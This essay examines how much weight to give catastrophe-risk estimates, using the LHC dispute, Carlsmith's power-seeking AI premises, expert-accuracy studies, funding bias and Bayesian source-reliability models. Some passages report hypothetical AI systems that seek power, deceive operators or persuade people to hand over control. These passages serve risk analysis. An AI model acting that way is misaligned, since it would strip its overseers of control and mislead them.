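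The possibility of a flaw in the argument usually lowers an alarming estimate. Suppose the director's argument gives a risk of 10% but has a 20% chance of being unsound, and the reader would put the risk at 1% without it. The formula then gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 8.2%. Ord and colleagues accept that uncertainty about an argument can move a probability either way. It raises the collider estimate because almost any other estimate would be higher than 1 in a billion.

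Facts about authors affect P(A), the probability that the argument is sound. If a physicist is careless or afraid for his job, his argument is more likely to contain a mistake, but this doesn't make black holes more dangerous. It also matters who has checked the work. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. If their authors took the same assumption from the same colleagues, that chance could be close to 1 in 1,000.

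### What a court could examine

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, asks what a judge should do if someone sues to stop the LHC. The judge can't assess the physics, and every expert witness has something at stake. Nearly 9,000 physicists were officially involved in CERN's experiments, so the judge would learn little from physicists' general view that the machine was safe. Johnson, a law professor, fears that courts will either refuse to hear such cases or let anyone halt any experiment too complicated for a judge to understand.

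Johnson proposes that courts should instead estimate the risk that the scientists are wrong, using evidence that judges know how to handle. Some of this evidence concerns the scientific work, such as how new the underlying theory is and how often the safety argument has changed. In 1999 physicists said that colliders would not have enough energy to make black holes. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might have enough if space has extra dimensions. Physicists then argued that any black holes would evaporate, until a leading theorist questioned this in 2004 and CERN stopped relying on that argument. A judge can also look at earlier mistakes. Johnson recounts that one group of physicists calculated that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth was below 1 in 5,000, and called this a comfortable margin. They revised their paper after the physicist Adrian Kent criticised it.

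The rest of the evidence concerns the scientists and their institution. Johnson wants courts to examine whether people at CERN could raise doubts without harming their careers, and whether staff who had spent years on the machine could bear to believe it was dangerous. He cites the investigators of the *Columbia* space shuttle disaster, who held that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle. Courts can compel testimony and the release of documents, so they may learn things about an institution that outsiders can't.

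Johnson thinks that in a debate among physicists, a scientist can fairly tell critics to point to a specific mistake or keep quiet. He thinks this demand is unfair when scientists use their argument to justify exposing everyone else to a risk. He considers a disaster at the LHC unlikely but plausible enough to deserve a hearing, and takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the collider.

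Johnson is right that a judge who can't follow the physics can still learn something about P(A). But his evidence varies in quality. He mentions that a physicist who defended the LHC had written a popular book that got a distance wrong by a factor of about a million. That physicist didn't write the safety paper, so the mistake is very weak evidence about the paper's quality. Ambition, loyalty and sunk costs also exist in nearly every large laboratory, including those that judged their risks correctly. Most of Johnson's examples of flawed institutions had disasters. To know how much an institution's culture should lower P(A), a judge would also need to know how often institutions with a similar culture got things right.

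### Carlsmith's six premises

In the collider case, specialists can check most of the argument. With AI, the steps may be easy to follow while their probabilities remain a matter of judgment. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a well-known example. It divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column of the table adds ten percentage points to each of his figures, capped at 100%.

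| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still seem worth using | 40% | 50% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 75% |
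| This goes on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 13%** |

Lowering each figure by ten points instead gives about 1.6%. Someone could read Carlsmith's reasons for the third premise carefully and still not know whether they support 40% or 50%. Yet differences of that size across all six premises move the total from under 2% to 13%. Carlsmith himself later changed his estimate, putting the overall risk at more than 10% in 2022.

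Readers can check Carlsmith's multiplication and whether his six premises together amount to a catastrophe, and who he is makes no difference to either check. They can also replace his probabilities with their own and see where they disagree with him. But anyone who accepts his 40% because he said it is trusting his judgment, and may reasonably want to know what could have influenced it. A small bias matters more in a chain like this because it may affect every premise in the same direction. Adding ten percentage points to each probability multiplies the result by two and a half.

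Choosing the premises is also a judgment. The 5% covers only catastrophes in which every premise holds, so a reader who accepts every figure may still think the total risk from AI is higher. An estimator who wants reassurance could lower the estimate by adding more conditions that each sound reasonable.

### How much of a typical estimate is judgment?

Few estimators show as much of their reasoning as Carlsmith. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 66 sources and found that 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. The tournament and the surveys of AI researchers that followed the review also collected people's opinions.

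Estimates that use models and data also depend on judgment. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on making influenza more dangerous would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which combines the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that safety measures fail to contain it, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. A reader could check the arithmetic in both and still not know which to believe. Their review also mentions an estimate of the risk of nuclear war whose author openly selected his evidence so that he would not seem "alarmist".

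Estimators could let readers check more of their judgment. For example, they could say how far each piece of evidence moved them, separately from what they believed at the start, so that readers could start from a different prior. Beard and colleagues found that nobody in the field had yet done this well.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that others can check almost nothing in an AI risk estimate. They say a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, by deducing it from a reliable theory, or by asking people to trust the forecaster's judgment. In their view, asteroid forecasters can use both past cases and theory, while AI forecasters have neither and must ask for trust. They looked at the explanations forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found mostly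 speculation, such as that an AI might persuade the people who run critical systems to hand over control, or might go into space for resources and leave us alone. They conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes a different view. It compares the warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. Decision-makers often have to use rough and disputed probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice and carries risks.

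Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with what a government can justify to the people its policies will burden, and it is reasonable to ask for more than a hunch there. A private reader only has to decide what to believe. But Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that the forecasters' hunches about AI are no more credible than anyone else's, and the lack of a model doesn't establish that. People can be good at judging things they can't explain. To find out whether these forecasters are, we would have to check their accuracy, which we can't do by reading their explanations.

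### Is it fair to question a judgment call?

Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, defends asking where a judgment came from. He discusses whether preventing human extinction makes the long-run future better, not how likely extinction is, but both questions raise the same problem. Two experts could consider every argument and still disagree because they weigh the arguments differently, and neither could give a further reason for their weighing. Buhler suggests that evolution may have favoured optimism about humanity's future because optimists had more children. If that explains why some people judge the arguments to favour preventing extinction, we have less reason to trust their judgment.

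Buhler argues that this is not a genetic fallacy, provided that judgment calls decide the matter. He quotes the philosopher Guy Kahane, who thought that a belief's origin matters most to its justification "when reasons have run out". Once we have examined the arguments and only the weighing is left, the main question is how reliable that weighing is. Buhler adds that his argument would undercut the optimistic view without supporting the pessimistic one.

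The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that if judgment calls can't justify beliefs, we can't justify believing anything, since we can't prove that the external world exists or that the universe didn't appear five minutes ago complete with false memories. Buhler answered that he only wanted to know whether these particular judgment calls were reliable, and had not rejected all of them. Chappell thought that we can't tell which sources of philosophical belief are reliable until we know which philosophical beliefs are true. Pain *is* bad, for example, so we don't doubt our belief that it is, even though evolution probably disposed us to hold it.

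Buhler then imagined a woman who believes that it is good for more people to exist, but only because this belief helped her ancestors to reproduce. He suggested that this origin would discredit her belief. Chappell replied that philosophical truths don't cause anything, so every philosophical belief has a causal explanation that has nothing to do with its truth. If that were enough to discredit a belief, no philosophical belief would survive. He recommends examining the belief in light of everything else we think, and keeping it if it still seems right.

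Chappell's reply is a good answer to anyone who would reject an estimate merely because it involves judgment. That rule would also exclude low estimates and most beliefs about the future. But the reply works less well for catastrophe estimates than for ethics, because whether a virus can spread through the air, or whether an AI system will deceive its operators, does have effects that people can observe. We can sometimes find out whether an estimator's judgment responds to those effects by comparing her judgments on similar questions with what happened, without already knowing whether the catastrophe will occur.

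Chappell is also describing someone who already holds a belief and finds that it still seems right. To a reader deciding whether to adopt Carlsmith's 40%, however, the figure may not seem right or wrong, and his only reason for accepting it may be that Carlsmith has good judgment. If he learns that Carlsmith's judgment is poor on such questions, he can't keep the 40% on the ground that it still seems right to Carlsmith.

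Another commenter, Cody Fenwick, raised the more practical objection to Buhler that it is easy to invent an evolutionary story for almost any belief. Pessimism might also have helped our ancestors, by making them alert to danger. Fenwick wanted findings from evolutionary psychology before he would treat the optimistic view as suspect. His standard, like Vavova's principle, requires positive evidence of error, and a reader who wants to discount Carlsmith's 40% should have such evidence too.

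## Which facts about an estimator predict accuracy

Suppose the pandemic director is a professor with thirty years' experience who takes money from frightened donors and whose friends all expect the worst. Each of these facts could plausibly affect her judgment. To find out whether it does, someone has to ask many people questions with known answers and check whether people like her are more or less accurate than the rest.

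A fact that predicts someone's estimate may not predict their error. If a survey found that anxious people give higher probabilities of extinction than calm people, we still wouldn't know which group was closer to the truth. Nobody can score extinction forecasts against outcomes, so researchers have measured accuracy on other questions, and readers have to decide how far those results apply to extinction.

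### Standing

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether experts respected by their peers give better answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 professionals in fields such as public health, quarantine and frog ecology. Participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute each, then privately rated one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do. Everyone answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, saw the other answers, and answered again, usually after a discussion.

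People's ratings of their own expertise closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with a correlation of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). But the ratings were a poor guide to who came closest to the truth. In the final round, the correlation between status and accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.47 across the workshops, and none of the six correlations was statistically significant. The average of a group's final answers generally did about as well as the group's most respected member, or better.

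Status may still help predict accuracy. In a workshop of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and one workshop of that size only just missed it. The six final-round correlations between status and accuracy, weighted by number of participants, average about 0.18 in favour of the better-regarded experts. Someone who picked experts by reputation would do slightly better than someone who picked at random, but would often pick the wrong one. Nearly all the participants had relevant training, so the workshops did not test whether experts do better than laypeople, which they generally do within their own field.

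*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar test of 76 people, most of whom had previously given expert advice on the Great Barrier Reef. Their title, age, nationality and type of employer made no clear difference to their accuracy. The 54 who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who had not, but the researchers compared many characteristics, so one could easily show a difference by chance.

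For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, then waited up to two decades to see what happened. Their forecasts were little more accurate than giving every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple statistical rules. Doctorates and experience made little difference, and famous experts tended to do worse than obscure ones. How the experts thought mattered more. Those who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who relied on one big theory.

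Experience improves judgment in some jobs, such as weather forecasting, where people find out the next day whether they were right. Burgman and colleagues point out that evidence from such jobs may mislead us about experts who get little feedback. Someone who has studied extinction for thirty years has never had feedback on an extinction forecast. The director's experience is therefore a good reason to trust what she says about viruses, but a much weaker reason to trust her 10% estimate.

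### Performance on questions with known answers

The statistician Roger Cooke developed a way to test experts instead of relying on their reputations. An analyst asks each expert about quantities in their field, some of which the analyst can look up and the expert can't. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella (200 had).

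Experts get one score for giving ranges that contain the true values about as often as they should, and another for keeping those ranges narrow. An expert who gives ten 90% ranges should miss about once, so someone who misses seven times is badly overconfident. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, usually gives no weight to those below a threshold, and uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to questions whose true answers are unknown.

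*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analyses 49 such studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. A standard statistical test rejected the ranges of about three-quarters of the experts as inaccurate. All 530 had been selected as experts in some way before they were tested.

The weights are useful only if experts who do well on some questions also do well on others. To check this, the researchers set the weights using 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the results on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible 80/20 split. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the weights had made no difference, the chance of 42 or more successes would have been about 1 in 5 million.

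They also tested whether the differences between experts were just noise, caused by tiredness, distraction or a lucky set of questions. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the experts 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of real people's answers. If the differences were noise, average accuracy in the real panel should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers still expect that noise could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

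The improvement from performance weighting was fairly modest, however. Averaging the experts' middle values gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as combining their whole ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the ranges, and weighting by performance reduced the error only by a further factor of about 1.13. That comparison used the same questions that had set the weights, so it probably overstates the benefit of weighting.

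Cooke has an interest in whether Cooke's method works, and earlier tests by other people gave mixed results. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes three of these tests. In one, performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could have been luck. Another team ran the other two, and only the first of those found a significant advantage for performance weights. Colson and Cooke argue that the way these tests left out one question at a time was biased against performance weights. The data are public, so a reader who doubts Cooke's impartiality can ask a statistician to repeat the analysis.

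Studies that weight experts by their scores on test questions support the method better than they support any particular expert's weight. One study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. When the analysts set the weights using only 13 of the questions, the choice of questions could move any one of seven experts from having no influence to deciding the result alone. A reader therefore can't conclude much from how the director did on five or six forecasts.

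Forecasting contests also suggest that past performance carries over to new questions. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes a four-year contest in predicting world events, which a research agency of the US intelligence services ran from 2011. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers won it with a team of volunteers. They had picked out the most accurate 2% as superforecasters and grouped them together. Such contests usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), the superforecasters' combined forecasts scored 0.146, against 0.195 for ordinary forecasters.

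Both methods need questions whose answers eventually become known. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that even in ordinary risk studies, people rarely observe the quantities they wanted to know. An analyst could still test the director on the size of future outbreaks or the frequency of laboratory accidents. Good results would be a reason to trust those parts of her argument and a weaker reason to trust her final figure.

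### Money

The clearest evidence that a financial tie can predict a conclusion comes from research on medical trials. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device trials by who paid for them. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials at more than 8,000. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

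Companies may get more favorable results partly by testing products they already expect to succeed, which would be no reason to disbelieve those results. But conclusions also agreed with results less often in sponsored papers than in other papers. Lundh and colleagues found that the usual checks on trial quality could not explain why sponsored trials had more favorable results. A careful reader may therefore have some reason to discount a sponsored trial even after finding nothing wrong with it.

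The effect can be much larger. *Why review articles on the health-effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 written by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%) (BMJ, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*). After allowing for each article's quality, topic, date and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of this conclusion were 88 times as high for authors with industry links, although the sample was so small that the true figure could be anywhere between 16 and 477.

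Passive smoking is harmful, so in this case the financial tie predicted error as well as opinion. A reader in the 1990s who knew about the tie would have been right to give almost no weight to an industry author's reassurance, since those authors gave it nearly every time. We still can't tell from the tie how they came to their view. The industry may have influenced some of them and sought out others because they already doubted the danger.

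A study that finds no significant effect of funding may have been too small to detect one. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reviewed 67 trials of bacteria and related ingredients added to infant formula, and found no significant link between the sponsor and the conclusion. But 80% of the industry's trials were positive, against 64% of those with other declared funding. The ratio of 1.26 is close to the one in the review of drug trials. The second group had only 11 trials, so the researchers had little chance of detecting a difference of this size.

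These studies make it reasonable to ask who pays an estimator, but a reader can't use them to decide whether to divide the director's 10% by two or by seven. A financial tie multiplied the chance of a convenient conclusion by about seven in the reviews of passive smoking, but raised it by only about a quarter in drug trials. We have no reason to expect either figure to apply to extinction. Researchers in drug trials and smoking reviews also judge whether something works or does harm, whereas an estimator chooses a number, which a motive could move slightly or a great deal.

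The direction of the bias is also less clear. A drug company wants its drug to work, but an estimator's motives can push a figure either way. To measure how money affects catastrophe estimates, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar people with and without a financial stake who had estimated the same hazard. There are so few estimators that such people would be hard to find, and the comparison would show only how far the two groups differed. People could learn more from the passive-smoking studies because there was other evidence about passive smoking.

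### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best attempt so far to directly study people who estimate the risk of catastrophe. Its 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then debated them with the other group. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. It treats the results as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, but acknowledges that they may be wrong.

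The gap between experts and superforecasters was wider for worse disasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%, a difference of about a factor of two. For extinction, the difference was a factor of six. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This suggests that a general outlook, not only knowledge of one hazard, affects people's estimates. If so, one person's high estimates for all three hazards are not three separate pieces of evidence.

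A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the outlook might come from personality. He noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which would raise their estimates. He proposed giving everyone a personality test. Such a test might explain why the groups disagreed, but it couldn't show which group was right, because people can be too open to strange ideas or not open enough.

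By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of its tournament's 172 questions, on subjects including renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

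Participants who were more accurate on these questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction. The institute divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views of the risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. This comparison therefore doesn't support preferring the superforecasters' 1% because they forecast better, or the experts' 6% because they know more.

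The two groups' overall scores were similar, but the results differed somewhat by topic. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI systems did | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the observed score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
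| Reached the observed score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reached the observed score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected a larger fall in the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, but the cost stayed higher than either group had forecast. In both subjects the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology.

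The AI results are a good reason to reconsider an estimate that depends on slow progress. They are a weaker reason to prefer the experts' judgment in general, because the four results are closely related and may reflect a single surprise about how fast AI improved. They also don't show that AI is as dangerous as the experts thought. If a superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% for extinction through AI assumed that machines would not win mathematical olympiads for many years, dropping that assumption could raise the estimate a good deal. But the estimate could stay the same if the superforecaster's main reason was that people would keep control of even very capable machines.

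### Discounting twice for the same fault

A long record on similar questions already includes the effects of the estimator's training, friends and donors, so far as these affect accuracy. If we write "error" for how far off a new estimate is likely to be, then approximately

P(error | record, background) = P(error | record).

Once we know an estimator's track record, their background adds no further information about their accuracy, just as knowing who wrote an argument adds nothing once we have the full argument. This rule is an inference that studies of experts have not directly established. Burgman and colleagues compared status with accuracy, and Cooke and colleagues showed that accuracy on some questions predicts accuracy on others. Testing the rule would require checking whether status or funding still predicts errors among people with equally good records.

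Readers who ignore the rule count the same fault twice. Suppose again that the director's hundred forecasts about outbreaks have averaged three times too high, and that a reader has therefore corrected her 10% to about 3.3%. He then learns about her donors and halves the figure to about 1.7%. But if the donors make her exaggerate, they have probably done so all along, and the factor of three already includes their influence, so they are not a reason to lower the estimate further.

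A reader can trust an estimator too much by giving credit for a title on top of a track record he has already seen. "Superforecaster" summarizes a person's past scores, so it adds nothing for a reader who has seen those scores. Similarly, a reader who has seen how an expert performs on a large number of questions in her subject should not give her extra credit for being a professor.

Critics also often double count when an estimator has no track record. A critic may say that an estimator works for an AI safety organisation, attends effective altruist meetings and has friends who expect disaster, and discount the estimate for each fact. These facts often go together, because people find jobs through friends and friends through jobs. If they affect the estimate, they may all do so by surrounding the estimator with people who give high numbers. In that case, the critic should ask how much that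 one influence matters, because the third fact adds little to the first two.

Other facts about an estimator still help predict accuracy when the track record is short. The experts whose weights changed so much in the ice-sheet study had each answered 16 questions, and many estimators have made fewer checkable forecasts than that. But the studies of status suggest that titles and reputation won't help much.

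The record must also come from conditions in which the suspected influence was present. If the director made her hundred forecasts privately for a hospital, where no donor would see them, they might be accurate even though the 10% in her fundraising letter is not. Her donors would then be a separate reason to doubt that figure. Similarly, if someone chose which forecasts to publish after they came true, we can infer little from them about the accuracy of the rest.

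### Can short-range skill carry over to a century?

Someone can be excellent at predicting next year's elections and still be unable to predict whether humanity will survive until 2100. Questions in forecasting contests differ from questions about extinction. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* points out that contest questions are carefully defined so that everyone can agree on the answer, while real problems are messier. Contestants also get regular feedback, and the events they predict are often similar to earlier ones. Superforecasters are a small fraction of contestants, who were themselves volunteers.

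The scores from the persuasion tournament strengthen this objection. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that always predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur. Applied to human extinction, the same rule would be right every year until extinction happened. A forecaster can therefore score well on such questions by expecting little to happen, which is usually sensible but does not help identify the rare cases when something will.

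Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, accept much of this. They say ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to predicting extinction, because feedback comes slowly and nobody is sure which earlier events to watch. One of their remedies is to ask about possible steps toward a disaster. For example, they imagine a war between great powers in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people with nuclear and biological weapons. Forecasters can predict events that might lead to that war and find out within a few years whether they were right.

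In a separate but similar project on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most. Short-range accuracy is more relevant here because both sides have said in advance why the answers matter, but that relevance still depends on whether they chose the right questions.

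Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, which doesn't require waiting to see what happens. In the persuasion tournament, those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have predicted well because their own views were typical. People often assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a typical view will predict typical answers fairly well, whether or not the view is correct. Another possibility is that people who understand others' thinking have good judgment themselves, which would be evidence for the lower estimates. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. That is some reason to doubt their judgment in general, but only a slight reason to think they had misjudged AI.

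It also matters which successful forecasters a reader consults. Another commenter on the institute's announcement listed forecasters who had done especially well in a public contest, including the group Samotsvety and the site Metaculus. He noted that they gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He also warned that the sample was tiny, that people in the same community influence one another, and that he leaned toward higher estimates himself. Still, a reader who says that good forecasters are not worried about AI should explain why they exclude these forecasters.

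If success on two-year questions is weak evidence of accuracy about 2100, a doctorate and a long career may be even weaker evidence, since neither did much to predict accuracy on easier questions. A forecasting record should count for the parts of an argument that resemble the questions on which the estimator earned it. A good record of forecasting AI benchmark results is a reason to listen to someone about how capable AI systems will be in five years, but a much weaker reason to listen to them about whether such systems would kill everyone.

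More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. The institute plans to check whether the people who do well on them also did well on the first 38, and whether their views on extinction differ from those of other forecasters. If skill fades noticeably between two years and eight, there will be little reason to rely on it for 2100. If it doesn't, the case for trusting good forecasters will be stronger, although forecasts for most of the century will still be untested.

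## Calculating how far to discount an estimate

A reader who suspects that donors have influenced the pandemic director may still not know what to believe after hearing her 10% estimate. To work that out, he has to put numbers on his suspicion. Nobody has measured the quantities he needs for catastrophe estimates, so every input below is illustrative. The calculations are still useful because they show which inputs matter most and which common ways of discounting are mistakes.

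### An estimator with a known leaning

Suppose an engineered disease is either a serious hazard, with a 10% chance of killing everyone this century, or a slight one, with a 0.1% chance. Before hearing from the director, the reader gives a probability of 0.2 to its being serious. If it is serious, she has a 0.9 chance of publishing a high estimate. Let f be the chance that she would publish a high estimate even if the hazard were slight. Then

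P(serious | high estimate) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × f).

| f | Calculation | P(serious) | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) | 0.69 | 7.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) | 0.27 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72) | 0.20 | 2.1% |

The last column averages the two possible risks, weighted by their probabilities. In the top row, for example, 0.69 × 10% + 0.31 × 0.1% is about 7%. In the bottom row, the director is equally likely to publish a high estimate whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%, so the reader stays at his prior.

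He can't replace this calculation with a standard reduction, such as halving every estimate from someone with a financial stake. Raising f from 0.1 to 0.6 cuts the overall risk in the table from 7.0% to 2.8%. If he had started at 0.9 instead of 0.2, the same change would have cut it only from 9.9% to 9.3%, because he would already have had other reasons to worry.

An estimator who leans towards alarm is also more informative when her estimate is low. If f is 0.6, the director has a 0.1 chance of publishing a low estimate when the hazard is serious and a 0.4 chance when it is slight. A low estimate from her would lower the reader's probability of a serious hazard from 0.20 to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.32), or about 0.06.

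### Warnings against interest

Now suppose the warning comes from the head of a company that sells equipment for this kind of research and would lose customers if people thought it dangerous. He has a 0.3 chance of warning the public if the hazard is serious and a 0.02 chance if it is slight. After he warns them,

P(serious | warning) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.06 / 0.076 = 0.79.

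He would keep quiet about most serious hazards, but his warning is stronger evidence than the director's, even when f is only 0.1. His warning is 15 times as likely if the hazard is serious as if it is not, while hers is 9 times as likely. His reassurance is weak evidence and would lower the reader's probability only from 0.20 to 0.15.

This result depends on understanding his motive correctly. If a frightening warning also makes the company's products look powerful and attracts investors, he might have a 0.2 chance of issuing one when the hazard is slight. The posterior then drops to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.16), or 0.27, the same as for the director when f is 0.6. People who disagree about why the heads of AI companies signed a warning of extinction therefore also disagree about how strong the warning is as evidence.

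How far to discount a warning also depends on how many people in the same position said nothing. If a hundred executives each had an independent 2% chance of warning about a slight hazard, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. If the hazard were serious, about thirty should have spoken up. If only one of the hundred gave a warning, that would be evidence that the hazard is slight, even though a warning from the only executive in the industry would be alarming.

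### When the reader doesn't know how reliable the estimator is

Readers often don't know an estimator's leanings. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) gives a simple model of a scientific instrument that is either always right or no better than a random device. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) discusses applying this model to people.

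Suppose the reader thinks there is an even chance that the director is reliable. If she is, she says "high" exactly when the hazard is serious. If she isn't, she says "high" half the time, whatever the truth. The reader's prior for a serious hazard is still 0.2.

| Case | Probability beforehand | Chance she says "high" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, serious | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
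| Reliable, slight | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreliable, serious | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Unreliable, slight | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.35. Cases where the hazard is serious account for 0.15 of that total, so the reader's probability that it is serious rises from 0.20 to 0.15 / 0.35, or 0.43. Cases where the director is reliable account for 0.10, so his probability that she is reliable falls from 0.50 to 0.10 / 0.35, or 0.29.

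His trust in her fell because her answer surprised him. He thought the hazard was probably slight, so he gave a reliable director a 20% chance of saying "high" and an unreliable one a 50% chance. In this model, trust falls whenever the reader's prior is lower than the chance that an unreliable source would say "high". A reader with a prior of 80% would have trusted her more after hearing her answer, putting the probability that she is reliable at 62%.

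*Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) points out that an unlikely claim doesn't always damage a source's credibility. If a newspaper prints the winning number in a fair lottery with a million tickets, that number was very unlikely to win. But a newspaper that made a mistake would also have been very unlikely to print that particular number, so readers have no reason to doubt it. A high catastrophe estimate is different because an unreliable estimator could easily produce one.

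Agreement can restore some of the lost trust. If a second, independent source with the same characteristics also says "high", the probability of a serious hazard rises to 0.69, and trust in the director recovers from 0.29 to 0.46. A second "high" from the director herself would raise the probability of a serious hazard only to 0.56. Even that is too high if she is just repeating her estimate in another interview, since repetition usually adds no evidence. The probability rises because the model assumes that an unreliable source picks its answer at random each time, an assumption that Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* identifies as one of the model's limitations.

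The model also needs adjusting when a source reports only a sign of danger, such as an experiment that made a virus spread more easily. Bovens and Hartmann give an example in which the sign has a 75% chance of appearing if a hypothesis is true and a 25% chance if it is false. If every other probability in the model is 50%, a positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 63%. A direct report that the hypothesis is true would raise it to 75%.

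### How a prior can protect itself

Suppose the reader had started with a probability of only 0.01 that the disease was serious. After the director said "high", he would raise it to 0.03, but his trust in her would fall from 0.50 to 0.02. If she then warned him about a different hazard that he considered 0.20 likely, he would raise that probability only to 0.21. He would largely ignore her warning because she had disagreed with him once, without having checked any of her forecasts.

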